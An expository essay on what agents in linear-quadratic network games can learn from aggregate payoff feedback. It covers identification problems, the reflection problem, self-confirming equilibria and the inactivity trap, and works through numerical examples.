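# What agents can learn from equilibrium data when they observe only aggregate feedback

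## The setting: agents that learn from a system they belong to

An agent often learns about other agents only through the total effect of their actions. A firm sees its own sales but not its rivals' plans, and a driver sees how long the trip took but not who else was on the road. Economists and game theorists study what such an agent can learn from totals, especially once everyone has stopped adjusting and the totals repeat. Often the agent can learn enough to act well without learning why the action is a good one. But it can also settle on a poor action or a badly wrong belief and see nothing afterwards that gives it a reason to reconsider.

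Battigalli, Panebianco and Pin (2023) build the theory in *Learning and selfconfirming equilibria in network games* around a user of a social platform who decides how much to post. The user's payoff depends on which followers are active and how they respond to the posts, but the user observes only the overall payoff. Even a published score may be only a total. Reddit, for example, gives each user a karma score but keeps the formula private.

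People do seem to use such totals to guide their behaviour. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed over a million posts by more than 4,000 people on Instagram and three discussion forums, and found that people posted again sooner when their posts had been earning more likes. For about 70% of the Instagram users, a model in which likes affect the timing of posts fitted better than one in which each person has a fixed habit. An experiment with 176 participants, in which the researchers set the rate of likes, supported a causal interpretation. Likes are surely not the only reward for posting, so these results support the general mechanism but not any exact payoff formula.

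Users know much less about what produces the total. Bernstein, Bakshy and colleagues compared survey answers with Facebook's logs and found that people guessed their audience at 27% of its true size. Villagers also do badly, so the problem is not confined to online life, where the audience is out of sight. Breza, Chandrasekhar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2018), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, asked 4,554 people in 75 Indian villages whether random pairs of households there had ties to each other, and 46% could not offer a guess. Feltham, Forastiere and Christakis (2025), in *Cognitive representations of social networks in isolated villages*, asked 10,072 adults in Honduras similar questions. Respondents knew very well who was related to whom, but they assumed that relatives spend their free time together. When two relatives did not, respondents said they did about 92% of the time.

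### The game

The theory needs a game simple enough to solve by hand. Each agent i chooses an action a_i, a number that is zero or more, such as the amount of posting. A weight z_ij measures how strongly agent j's action affects i. It is positive if j's activity makes i's own activity more rewarding, negative if it spoils it, and zero if j makes no difference to i. Multiplying each of the other agents' actions by its weight and adding up gives the aggregate:

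x_i = sum over j of z_ij a_j

Agent i's payoff is then

α_i a_i − a_i²/2 + a_i x_i

The first term is the benefit i would get from acting alone, and α_i (always positive) sets its size. The second is a penalty that grows faster and faster as i does more. The third is the effect of the others, which scales with i's own action, so a user who posts a lot gains more from a friendly audience and loses more from a hostile one.

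Setting the slope of the payoff with respect to a_i to zero gives α_i + x_i − a_i = 0, so the best reply to a given x_i is a_i = α_i + x_i when this is positive, and zero otherwise. The game is called linear-quadratic because the payoff is quadratic and the best reply is linear. *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2006) introduced this kind of payoff for agents on a network.

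Other agents affect agent i's decision only through the aggregate x_i. Two users with the same α and the same aggregate should post the same amount, even if their followers are completely different. An agent can therefore do well while knowing almost nothing about the network, and it learns little about the network from doing well.

Feedback is whatever the agent observes after acting. Battigalli and colleagues assume that each agent knows its own α_i and the form of its payoff, and afterwards sees the payoff it received. It sees no weights and no one else's action. It may not even know that other agents exist, and may think of x_i as something like the weather. An agent with a positive action can still recover the aggregate, by rearranging the payoff formula:

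x_i = (payoff / a_i) − α_i + a_i/2

An agent that does nothing earns zero whatever x_i is, so it cannot run this calculation. *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies a closely related game in which agents see x_i directly but with random noise added, and again cannot see the individual actions or the weights. Both setups provide aggregate feedback, meaning an observation that reveals a total but not its parts.

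In a Nash equilibrium, each player's action is a best reply to what the others actually do, so nobody could gain by changing their own action alone. John Nash defined it in his 1950 thesis. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) recounts that the thesis ends with two interpretations. The first treats equilibrium as the rational prediction of how rational players would behave. The second, which Nash called "mass action", doesn't require such reasoning. Players build up experience of the payoffs from their own actions, and equilibrium is where this process comes to rest. This second interpretation fits an agent who sees only totals.

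### Three agents in a line

The smallest interesting network has three agents in a line. The middle agent is linked to both ends, which are not linked to each other. In this example, α is 0.1 for every agent and each link has weight 0.2 in both directions. Battigalli and colleagues use the same three-agent line.

By symmetry the two ends play the same action. Call it e, and call the middle agent's action m. The best replies are

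e = 0.1 + 0.2m
m = 0.1 + 0.2(e + e) = 0.1 + 0.4e

Substituting the second equation into the first gives e = 0.12 + 0.08e, so e = 0.12/0.92 = 0.1304 and m = 0.1522. The middle agent's aggregate is 0.4 × 0.1304 = 0.0522, and each end agent's is 0.2 × 0.1522 = 0.0304. With no neighbours, all three would play 0.1.

The agents in the line don't have to solve these equations. Each can start by expecting an aggregate of zero, play its best reply, work out the true aggregate from its payoff, and expect that aggregate next time.

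| Round | End agents play | Middle agent expects | Middle agent plays | Middle agent's true aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.0400 |
| 2 | 0.1200 | 0.0400 | 0.1400 | 0.0480 |
| 3 | 0.1280 | 0.0480 | 0.1480 | 0.0512 |
| 4 | 0.1296 | 0.0512 | 0.1512 | 0.0518 |
| 5 | 0.1302 | 0.0518 | 0.1518 | 0.0521 |
| At rest | 0.1304 | 0.0522 | 0.1522 | 0.0522 |

After five rounds everyone is within 0.0004 of the Nash equilibrium. The steps shrink because an effect weakens each time it crosses a link. In round 2 each agent responds to its neighbours' basic activity. In round 3 it responds to their responses, which partly reflect its own earlier action. Any gap from equilibrium falls to 8% of its size every two rounds, because a trip from the middle to the ends and back multiplies it by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

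This would fail with stronger links. In general, it requires the spectral radius of the table of weights, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, to be below 1. For this line it is about 0.28. With links above roughly 0.71 it would pass 1, and each round of replies would be larger than the last until the agents hit some outside limit on their activity. Ballester and colleagues show that, when interactions are weak enough in this sense, the equilibrium is unique and each agent's action is proportional to its Bonacich centrality, a count of all the paths through the network that start at that agent, with longer paths counting for less. The middle agent has the same tastes as the end agents and plays more only because its centrality is higher.

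Once the line is at rest, the middle agent earns 0.01158 in every round. From that it computes 0.01158/0.1522 − 0.1 + 0.0761 = 0.0522, which is what it expected, so it plays 0.1522 again and earns the same amount. Equilibrium data are observations like these, which agents collect once their beliefs and actions have stopped changing. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) traces the idea to the economist Frank Hahn, who held in 1973 that equilibrium requires "learning to be exhausted". Learning can be exhausted because the agent has found the truth or because further observations contain no new information.

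### Two ways to stay wrong

Most of the theory describes learners as Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation, then rescales the results so they sum to one. This raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted well and lowers the probability of those that predicted badly.

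Such a learner can go on being wrong forever for two quite different reasons, and coins are enough to show both.

Suppose someone repeatedly tosses a fair coin and a second coin, and tells the learner only whether the two landed the same way up. The learner wants to know whether the second coin lands heads 25% or 75% of the time, and one of these is true. A fair coin matches any other coin half the time, so both hypotheses give every report a probability of one half. Even after a million reports, the learner's beliefs are exactly the ones it started with. Identification fails here because the data cannot distinguish the true hypothesis from the false one, even though the learner considers both.

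Now suppose the learner watches a single fair coin directly, but its list of possible chances of heads contains only 25%, 30%, 60% and 90%. Esponda and Pouzo show with this example that the learner becomes certain of 60%. The closest competitor is 30%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% over 30% by 0.6/0.3, which is 2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, about 0.57. One of each multiplies them by 8/7, so after fifty heads and fifty tails, even odds become nearly 800 to 1. The learner's model, meaning its whole list of hypotheses, is misspecified because it leaves out the truth, and updating favours the hypothesis on the list that fits the data best.

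The first learner stays as unsure as it began and needs a different observation, such as a look at the second coin. The second learner grows more confident in something false even though its observations are good, and it needs a longer list.

Interacting agents can face both problems. The middle agent in the line faces the first, because two neighbours produce its aggregate of 0.0522 through links of 0.2, but one neighbour playing 0.1304 through a link of 0.4 would produce the same aggregate. The second affects a firm that thinks it is the only seller in its market. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies such firms. The price depends on the total output of all firms, but in each firm's model it depends only on that firm's own output, plus noise. No choice of parameters in that model can represent a market with competitors.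 These firms also cannot separate their own effect on the price from their rivals' effect, so both problems can occur in the same market and are easy to confuse.

Economists have named the equilibria that each failure allows. In a self-confirming equilibrium, agents act optimally on beliefs that may be wrong but that their own feedback does not contradict. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, they act optimally on whichever of their hypotheses fits their feedback best, even if none is true. Esponda and Pouzo distinguish the two, since an agent with an entirely correct model of the game can still hold false beliefs about situations that never come up.

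A false belief doesn't always lead to a worse action, either. If the middle agent thinks it has one neighbour instead of two, it still computes an aggregate of 0.0522 and plays 0.1522, its true best reply. It would discover its mistake only if something changed, such as an end agent leaving.

### Data of the learner's own making

Classical statistics mostly assumes that data come from a source that doesn't depend on who observes it or what they believe, as with a coin toss. Under that assumption, a learner will eventually find the truth if it is among the hypotheses the learner considers and the data can distinguish it from the others. An agent in a game doesn't have a data source that is fixed in this way.

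An agent's own action affects what it observes. When the platform user's activity is zero, their payoff carries no information about the followers, so a user who quits because the audience seems hostile also stops getting evidence that could show it isn't. An agent's action also affects its aggregate through other agents' responses. If the middle agent in the line raises its action by 0.01, each end agent responds by raising its own by 0.002, and in the next round the middle agent's aggregate is higher by 0.0008. An agent that assumes its aggregate is independent of its own actions will attribute this increase to a change in outside conditions.

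An agent that expects the last aggregate to repeat assumes that the rest of the system is stationary. Esponda and Pouzo point out that this assumption is generally false while other agents are still learning and becomes accurate only if their behaviour settles. In the table, the agent's forecast of its aggregate is too low by 0.04 in the first round, 0.008 in the second and 0.0032 in the third. These errors are the only visible sign that other agents are reacting, and they shrink toward zero as play approaches equilibrium.

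## Identification: why one total fits many networks

The middle agent in the line cannot tell two neighbours on links of 0.2 from one neighbour on a link of 0.4, because both produce an aggregate of 0.0522. Whether more data would help depends on why the agent cannot tell them apart. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, Manski (1992) separates the possible reasons by imagining a sample of unlimited size. Whatever such a sample would settle is a matter of statistical inference, and whatever it would leave open is a problem of identification. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) had already divided the task into two steps, first from the observations to their probability distribution and then from that distribution to the behaviour that generates it. More observations of the same kind improve only the first step.

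### Exact definitions

The symbol θ denotes a full list of the unknown features of an environment. For the middle agent, θ contains the weights on its neighbours and the neighbours' actions. Each θ implies a probability distribution for what the agent will observe, given how everyone is behaving. Two lists are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution. A parameter is identified if no two values of it are observationally equivalent, so that anyone who knew the distribution exactly could work out the parameter.

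In the economics dictionary entry *identification*, Dufour and Hsiao (2008) add a definition for cases where θ as a whole is not identified. A function of θ is still identified if it has the same value at all observationally equivalent values of θ. Their simplest example is a measurement whose average is the difference between two unknown numbers. The difference is identified but the numbers aren't, since 2 and 6 are as far apart as 102 and 106. If the researcher assumes that the second number is three times the first, a difference of 4 implies that the numbers are 2 and 6.

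That extra assumption did not come from the data. Lewbel (2018) notes in *The Identification Zoo* that identification always requires a model, even in a randomised experiment, because researchers must assume something about how the data arise. Lewbel also describes the identified set, which contains every value that is observationally equivalent to the true one. If the assumptions are strong enough, the set is a single point. Otherwise, it can be a narrow range or everything the researcher thought possible at the start.

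### One equation, many unknowns

At rest, an agent in a game with n players learns one number, its aggregate. That gives it one equation in n−1 unknown weights and n−1 unknown actions, and another round at rest repeats the same equation. The middle agent has four unknowns, and a platform user with 200 followers has 400.

Suppose agent 2, in the middle of the line between agents 1 and 3, sees each neighbour play 0.1304 but doesn't know the weights. Its equation is 0.1304 z_21 + 0.1304 z_23 = 0.0522, which reduces to z_21 + z_23 = 0.4. The true weights (0.2, 0.2) satisfy this, but so do (0.4, 0), (0, 0.4) and (0.6, −0.2). In the last case, agent 3 harms agent 2, and agent 1 more than offsets the harm.

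If agent 2 knows instead that both weights are 0.2 but can't see what the neighbours do, the equation becomes a_1 + a_3 = 0.2609. Both neighbours may be playing 0.1304, or one may be playing 0.2609 while the other does nothing.

An agent that sees only its payoff knows neither its weights nor its neighbors' actions, which adds an ambiguity that no amount of data can resolve. If its weights were half as large and its neighbors' actions twice as large, each product z_ij a_j would be the same. This holds in every round, including those before the system settles. Suppose agents 1 and 3 had α of 0.2 instead of 0.1 and responded to agent 2 with weight 0.4 instead of 0.2, while agent 2's weights on them were 0.1 instead of 0.2. They would play exactly twice as much in each round, and agent 2 would see the same aggregates, rising from 0.0400 to 0.0522 at equilibrium. Even experiments by agent 2 would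 not help, since its aggregate would respond to its actions in the same way in both environments.

Observing changing totals over more rounds doesn't identify the network either. After T rounds the agent has at most T different equations, but each round adds n−1 unknown actions to the n−1 unknown weights, for a total of (n−1)(T+1) unknowns. Any series of positive totals is consistent with a single neighbour of weight 1 whose action in each round equalled the total.

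### Enough for today's action, not for a forecast

As long as nothing changes, agent 2 can still play its best reply, because x_2 has the same value in every environment that fits the data. In Dufour and Hsiao's terms, the total is an identified function of unidentified parameters. Battigalli and colleagues call a belief about the aggregate a shallow conjecture, and a belief about the network and the other agents' actions a deep conjecture. In equilibrium, feedback determines the shallow conjecture of any agent with a positive action, but it is consistent with many deep ones.

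The trouble starts when the agent needs to know what would happen if something were different. Suppose agent 3 stops and agent 1 does not react. Agent 2 currently earns 0.0116. The pairs of weights in the table all fit that income, but imply quite different things about agent 3:

| Weights on agents 1 and 3 | Aggregate now | Aggregate if agent 3 stops | Agent 2's best reply then | Payoff lost after adjusting |
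|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.0522 | 0.0261 | 0.1261 | 0.0036 |
| 0.4 and 0 | 0.0522 | 0.0522 | 0.1522 | 0 |
| 0 and 0.4 | 0.0522 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.0066 |

Agent 2 would notice the new aggregate after one round and correct its action, so the mistake would affect its choice of action only briefly. The mistake matters more for decisions that agent 2 must make in advance. For example, if agent 3 asks for a payment to stay, the right price is somewhere between zero and 57% of agent 2's income, and agent 2 cannot narrow that range from the history of their dealings.

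Some forecasts are safe even so. If agent 2 knows that both neighbours are about to do 10% more, it can be sure that its aggregate will rise by 10%, to 0.0574, because the current data already contain the sum of the two effects. Assumptions can also narrow the others. If agent 2 is sure that neither neighbour does it harm, its aggregate after agent 3 stops must lie between 0 and 0.0522. If it knows only that each weight is between −1 and 1, the range is −0.0783 to 0.1304, which is too wide to be much use. (Battigalli and colleagues do assume that agents know some such bounds.)

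### The rank condition

If agent 2 sees each neighbour's action in every round, as well as its own aggregate, the only unknowns are the weights. These stay fixed, so each new round can add an independent equation. The weights are identified exactly when the table of neighbours' actions, with one row per round and one column per neighbour, has rank n−1, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others. When the actions are at rest, all the rows are the same, so the rank is 1 however many rounds agent 2 observes.

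Although the totals change on the way to equilibrium, they don't identify z_21 and z_23 separately. Agents 1 and 3 play the same action as each other in every round, so their columns are identical and each round gives the same equation, z_21 + z_23 = 0.4.

Agent 2 learns more when one neighbour moves differently from the other. Suppose agent 1 comes to enjoy posting more, and its α rises from 0.1 to 0.15. At the new equilibrium, agent 1 plays 0.1826, agent 3 plays 0.1326 and agent 2's aggregate is 0.0630. The new equation is 0.1826 z_21 + 0.1326 z_23 = 0.0630. Only z_21 = z_23 = 0.2 satisfies both this equation and the old one.

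When the rank falls short, the agent can still learn some combinations of the weights. Dufour and Hsiao explain that in a linear regression, like the one agent 2 runs here, the data identify those combinations of the coefficients that affected the outcome as the regressors varied. If two neighbours always move together, agent 2 can learn the sum of their weights but not how it is split between them.

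Noise is a different and much easier obstacle, because more rounds of data reduce its effect. Suppose agent 2 observes its aggregate with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.01, about a fifth of the aggregate. The neighbours' actions always add up to 0.2609 but differ by 0.001, half the time in one direction and half in the other. After 100 rounds, agent 2 can estimate the average of its two weights with a standard error of 0.004. For half the difference between the weights, the standard error is 1, several times larger than the weights. Reducing it to 0.01 takes a million rounds. If the neighbours' actions were always equal, agent 2 could not estimate this difference from any number of rounds.

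*Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) proves a general version. The information matrix measures how sensitive the distribution of the data is to small changes in the parameters. Under mild conditions, a parameter is locally identified (no other value close to it is observationally equivalent) exactly when this matrix is nonsingular, or invertible. For agent 2 at rest, all four entries of the matrix equal 0.0170 times the number of rounds divided by the variance of the noise, so the determinant is zero. More rounds or less noise would increase all four entries equally, leaving the determinant at zero.

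Control engineers use the term persistent excitation for inputs that keep varying in enough different ways. Zhu and Han assume it in their proof that learning agents converge. Each of their agents fits just one coefficient, so the total it uses as a predictor only has to not fade to zero. An agent that estimates a separate weight for each neighbour needs much more variation, but the variation tends to die out as everyone learns.

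Economists first encountered this problem in markets. The price and quantity in a market at equilibrium are the point where the supply and demand curves cross, and any number of pairs of curves could cross at that point. Lewbel credits Philip Wright with noticing in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve. Demand had shifted while supply had not, so the successive equilibria traced out the supply curve. If only demand shifts, say with people's incomes, the slope of the supply curve is identified but that of the demand curve isn't, since the data contain many points on the supply curve and, in effect, only one on the demand curve.

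### When the analyst sees everyone

An outside analyst who records every agent's action has more data than agent 2, but usually wants to know why people in the same group behave alike, and equilibrium makes that hard to learn too. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski 1991, a working paper published as a journal article in 1993) uses the example of teenagers who drop out of high school. There is an endogenous effect if a student is more likely to drop out because classmates do. There is an exogenous effect if the student is influenced by the classmates' background, such as their parents' income. Students may also behave alike because they have the same teachers, which economists call a correlated effect.

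Leave correlated effects aside, and suppose everyone belongs to one group and is influenced by all of it. Let w_i be agent i's own background, and suppose that

a_i = k + b × (average action) + c × w_i + d × (average background) + noise

where b is the endogenous effect and d the exogenous one. Averaging this equation over a large group, in which the noise cancels, gives

average action = (k + (c + d) × average background) / (1 − b)

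So the average action is a multiple of the average background, plus a constant. Substituting it back into the equation for a_i leaves average background with a single coefficient, (bc + d)/(1 − b). The analyst can measure that coefficient as precisely as the sample allows, and can measure c, but can't tell how much of the coefficient comes from b and how much from d. With c = 1, the coefficient is 1 if b = 0.5 and d = 0, but also if b = 0 and d = 1, in which case nobody responds to what others do.

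These worlds require different policies. A programme that directly raises everyone's action by 1 raises the average by 2 if b is 0.5, because people also respond to each other, but only by 1 if b is 0.

Manski called this the reflection problem because the group average is a less detailed reflection of the same behaviour that the analyst is trying to explain.

The same paper shows that the problem is worse for analysts who don't know which groups people belong to. Suppose an analyst has data on students' achievement, ability and ethnicity. One hypothesis is that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity and match their achievement, while ability has no direct effect. Another is that ability and ethnicity affect achievement directly and the achievement of others doesn't matter. Manski shows that both hypotheses fit any data if the analyst assumes nothing about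 the form of the relationships. Identification is possible only if the analyst knows the groups and the traits that define them are "moderately" related to the traits that affect behaviour directly. Manski thinks this is why economists who regard social effects as spurious and sociologists who regard them as fundamental have never come to agree.

### When the analyst knows the network

Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2009), in *Identification of peer effects through social networks*, found that much of the reflection problem comes from assuming that people interact in groups, where everyone is influenced by all the other members and by nobody outside. Real friendships are rarely like that. If a student's friend has a friend whom the student doesn't know, the stranger's background can affect the student only through the friend they share. That background can therefore serve as an instrument,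 a source of variation in the friend's behaviour that has no other route to the student.

In the line, for example, a shock that raised agent 1's α by 0.05 raised agent 2's action by 0.0109 and agent 3's by 0.0022. Agent 3 has no link to agent 1, so it must have been responding to agent 2. Dividing 0.0022 by 0.0109 gives 0.2, the weight that agent 3 places on agent 2.

The exact condition for identifying b and d involves three matrices. G records who influences whom, with each row scaled to add up to one. G² records the influences that arrive in two steps, from friends of friends. I is the identity matrix, which links each person only to themselves. As long as the traits have some effect on behaviour through the network, b and d are identified if none of I, G and G² is a linear combination of the other two. The condition holds in the line because G² connects agent 1 to agent 3, which neither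 I nor G does. If agents 1 and 3 were also linked, the line would become a triangle, where a friend's friend is either oneself or another friend. G² would then equal half of I plus half of G, and the analyst would face the reflection problem again.

In return, the analyst has to know the network exactly and assume that people's traits are unrelated to the unobserved influences on them. The second assumption often fails. Bramoullé and colleagues study students' leisure activities, and a school with good sports clubs will have active students whoever their friends are. They deal with this by allowing an unobserved shock common to the whole network, which uses up some of the information. The identification condition then fails for a star, a network in which everyone else is linked only to the centre. The line of three agents is the smallest star, so it solves the reflection problem only if the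 analyst can rule out a common shock.

Their own data on friendships in American secondary schools met the stricter condition, and they found that students do more when their friends do more. But they warn that identification can be weak in practice even where it holds in theory, as in the example of neighbours whose actions differ by 0.001. Identification also concerns only the size of the effect. *Peer Effects in Networks*, a later survey by Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, concludes that the motives behind peer effects are generally not identified. A student who joins a club because friends have joined may be conforming or may enjoy their company.

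### When the network is unknown

Most datasets don't record who influences whom. In *Identifying Network Ties from Panel Data*, de Paula, Rasul and Souza (2019) treat every link as an unknown and try to recover them all from repeated observations of the same agents. They need each agent's action and at least one trait that varies over time. From these, they estimate how every agent's action responds to every agent's trait. With 48 agents, there are 2,304 responses and 2,259 unknowns (2,256 possible links and the three effects b, c and d). Having more responses than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

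A small example from the paper shows how the method can work with three agents. Agent 3's action responds only to its own trait, with a coefficient of 0.4, and no one else responds to agent 3's trait. Agent 3 is therefore isolated, and 0.4 must be c, the pure effect of one's own trait. Agents 1 and 2 each respond to their own trait with a coefficient of 0.604 and to the other's with 0.681. The excess of 0.604 over 0.4 must arise because an agent's trait changes the partner's action, which in turn changes the agent's own. If b is the effect of the partner's action, then 0.604 = 0.4 + 0.681b, so b is 0.3. The partner's trait acts both directly, with effect d, and through the partner's action, so 0.681 = d + 0.604b and d is 0.5.

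Identification here relies heavily on the isolated agent, and in general the method depends on agents having different positions. de Paula and colleagues require that the diagonal of G² not be constant, which means roughly that some agents get back more of their own influence in two steps than others do. A ring of five agents shows why. In one version, each agent is influenced equally by the two next to it, with b = 0.5, c = 1 and d = 0.5. In the other, each is influenced only by the two agents it is not next to, with b = 1.5, c = 1 and d = −2.5. The two networks share no links, yet every agent's action responds to every agent's trait in the same way in both.

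The theorem rules out the second version, in which b = 1.5 would make each round of mutual influence larger than the one before, by assuming that effects die out as they spread. It also assumes that no agent influences itself and that the different routes of influence don't cancel exactly. One agent's links must also add up to a known number, because b and d affect the data only after being multiplied by the links. Doubling both b and d and halving every link would leave the data unchanged, much as doubling actions and halving weights changed nothing for agent 2. Under these assumptions at most two candidate networks remain, and only one does if the analyst also knows that b is positive and no link is negative. The result also requires that the network stay the same over the period, that the same b, c and d apply to everyone, and that the traits vary separately across agents and be unrelated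 to the noise (or that the analyst have instruments for them).

I think this result is compatible with Manski's view that an analyst has to know people's reference groups before studying social effects, because the two results are about different data. Manski's analyst sees each person once, whereas de Paula and colleagues follow the same agents through many separate shocks.

de Paula and colleagues applied the method to taxes in the 48 mainland US states from 1962 to 2015. The recovered network has fewer links than there are borders between states, and some links join states that are far apart, whereas earlier studies had assumed that governors watch the states next door. Delaware, a small state known for low taxes, has an outsized influence on the others. In simulations, where the true network is known, the method found most of the real links with only five periods of data and correctly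 left out more than 85% of the absent ones.

### Payoffs from a single equilibrium

An analyst who observes a game only once can't follow agents through repeated shocks. But in a large population, agents in different positions play differently. In *Estimation of Unknown Payoff Parameters in Large Network Games*, Al Taha and Parise (2023) use this variation to estimate the parameters of the payoff function without knowing who is linked to whom.

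In a hypothetical example, two large communities have no links between them. Each person is linked to 20% of their own community in the first and 50% in the second. Everyone's best reply is α plus the product of a strength s, the share of the community they are linked to, and the community's average action. The analyst sees people play 0.125 in the first community and 0.2 in the second. At equilibrium, 0.125 = α + 0.025s and 0.2 = α + 0.1s, so s is 1 and α is 0.1. Data from only one community would give one equation for two unknowns.

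Al Taha and Parise generalise this by computing the equilibrium that each possible parameter value would produce in an infinitely large population, then choosing the value whose equilibrium is closest to the observed one. The estimate converges to the true value as the population grows. The analyst must know each agent's type, such as its community or location, and the probabilities with which agents of each type form links. The equilibrium must also be unique. Al Taha and Parise assume that parameters far apart never produce nearly the same equilibrium, and verify this for several linear-quadratic games. The individual links remain unknown, so the method could estimate the strength of peer effects on a platform but not which follower matters to a given user.

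Often the analyst sees only some of the players, which makes an equilibrium model hard to test because each player's action depends on everyone else's. *Estimating Local Interactions Among Many Agents Who Observe Their Neighbors* (Canen, Schwartz and Song, 2019) replaces equilibrium with an assumption about people's beliefs. Each agent knows its own part of the network and supposes that its neighbours rank other people's importance the same way it does. Each agent's action then follows a simple linear formula that involves only nearby agents, and the analyst can estimate this formula from many local samples. The estimates depend on a rule of thumb that people may not follow, although the predictions approach those of equilibrium as agents become more sophisticated and better informed.

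What agents know about the network can matter as much as what the analyst knows. Breza and colleagues show that when people are unsure about links outside their own neighbourhood, their actions shift systematically, and an analyst who assumes they know the whole network will misjudge how strongly they influence each other. The risk is serious when people act on expectations they have not been able to check. It is much smaller in the line at rest, where agents who have never seen the network play exactly what fully informed agents would.

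## Self-confirming equilibrium: wrong beliefs that feedback does not contradict

The agents in the line can match fully informed agents because each stays active and its payoff depends on only one unknown, the aggregate. An agent that stops acting, or whose payoff also depends on a second unknown, can settle on an action that isn't its best reply without receiving feedback that reveals the mistake. Self-confirming equilibrium covers both cases.

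### The two conditions

Let x̂_i be the aggregate that agent i expects. A self-confirming equilibrium consists of an action and a belief for every agent that meet two conditions:

1. The action is optimal given the belief. In the linear-quadratic game, a_i = α_i + x̂_i when this is positive, and zero otherwise.
2. The belief is consistent with the feedback. When agents see only their payoffs, this means that each agent receives exactly the payoff it expected.

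In a Nash equilibrium, x̂_i must also equal the true x_i. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore self-confirming, but the reverse doesn't hold. The second condition applies to a belief only at the action the agent takes, so a belief can satisfy it and still be wrong about what every other action would earn.

Formenti (2026) recounts in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that the idea has two independent origins. Pierpaolo Battigalli proposed it as conjectural equilibrium in a 1987 undergraduate dissertation at Bocconi University. The current name comes from *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993). In their version, players see the moves that others make, so their beliefs must be correct about every situation that arises in play but can be wrong about the rest. For example, an employee who wrongly expects to be refused a raise may never ask for one,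 and so may hold that belief for a whole career.

Wrong beliefs don't always change the outcome. In two-player games where the players know the odds of any chance event, self-confirming equilibria produce the same outcomes as Nash equilibria. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) credits this result to Battigalli's dissertation. Agents in a network with aggregate feedback know much less because they see neither the weights nor the actions, and poorer feedback rules out fewer beliefs. Formenti extends self-confirming equilibrium to agents who suspect that all their hypotheses are wrong, and proves that even for them, more informative feedback can only shrink the set of equilibrium actions.

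In a self-confirming equilibrium, unlike a Berk–Nash equilibrium, agents can take mistaken actions even when their model is not mistaken. An agent may consider the true aggregate possible and still act on a false value that predicts the same feedback.

Battigalli and colleagues cite a general result about learning. If agents eventually act only on beliefs that fit their recent feedback, and their actions converge, then they converge to a self-confirming equilibrium, which need not be a Nash equilibrium.

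### The inactivity trap

Suppose first that others affect agent i only through its links, as in the game so far. Then, in equilibrium, every active agent has a correct shallow conjecture and plays a true best reply. So if every agent is always active, the self-confirming equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria. Agents are always active, for example, when they all know that none of the others can harm them, because each then has reason to play at least α.

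An inactive agent expects to earn zero and always does, so any belief that makes inactivity look best is automatically confirmed.

Suppose the middle agent in the line believes that its neighbours are hostile and expects an aggregate of −0.15. Its α is only 0.1, so it does nothing. Each end agent, with no active neighbour, plays 0.1. The middle agent's true aggregate is 0.04, and it would earn 0.0098 instead of zero by playing 0.14, but it never sees this. Its neighbours also lose, although their beliefs about their own aggregates are correct. Each earns 0.0050 instead of the 0.0085 it would earn if the middle agent were active.

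An agent can fall into this trap without starting out pessimistic. Battigalli and colleagues simulate a network of four agents, all active at first, in which agent 3 stops after two rounds and never returns. Agents 2 and 4 harm agent 3, each with a weight of −0.2, and every agent has an α of 0.1. Suppose agents 2 and 4 start out too optimistic and play 0.3 each. Agent 3 computes an aggregate of −0.12 and stops. Agents 2 and 4 soon correct their beliefs and settle at 0.15 and 0.125. Agent 3's aggregate is now only −0.055, so its best response is to play 0.045. But it stays inactive because it still expects −0.12, which was correct when it was last active.

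In this learning process an inactive agent keeps its last belief, so the number of inactive agents can rise but never fall. Agent 3 would have to expect an aggregate above −0.1 before acting again, so a small improvement in its outlook won't bring it back. Battigalli and colleagues suggest that platforms email inactive users about what is happening on the site because they understand this trap. The emails are weak evidence of this, because a platform would want lapsed users back whatever their reason for leaving.

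### Why there can be 2^n equilibria

The trap lets us list all the self-confirming equilibria of a game with only local effects. Any set of agents who could believe that acting would hurt them can be inactive. The remaining agents know their aggregates because they are active, so they play a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game among themselves. The inactive agents know nothing that contradicts their beliefs.

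If every agent could hold such a belief, and each smaller game has exactly one equilibrium in which everyone is active, there is one self-confirming equilibrium for each subset of the agents. With n agents, that makes 2^n equilibria, counting the one for the empty subset. The line of three has eight, and a network of 30 agents has over a billion. Battigalli and colleagues show that the condition on the smaller games holds if every weight is smaller than 1/n in absolute value.

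A working-paper version by Battigalli and colleagues has a clean example with four agents, each with an α of 0.1. All the links have weight 0.2, but they run in particular directions. Agent 4 affects agent 1, agents 1 and 3 affect agent 4, all three of these affect agent 2, and nobody affects agent 3. The game has one Nash equilibrium and 16 self-confirming equilibria, including these six:

| Active agents | Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays | Agent 3 plays | Agent 4 plays |
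|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (Nash) | 0.1292 | 0.1750 | 0.1000 | 0.1458 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 0.1250 | 0.1500 | 0 | 0.1250 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.1440 | 0.1000 | 0.1200 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.1000 | 0.1400 | 0.1000 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.1000 | 0.1200 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

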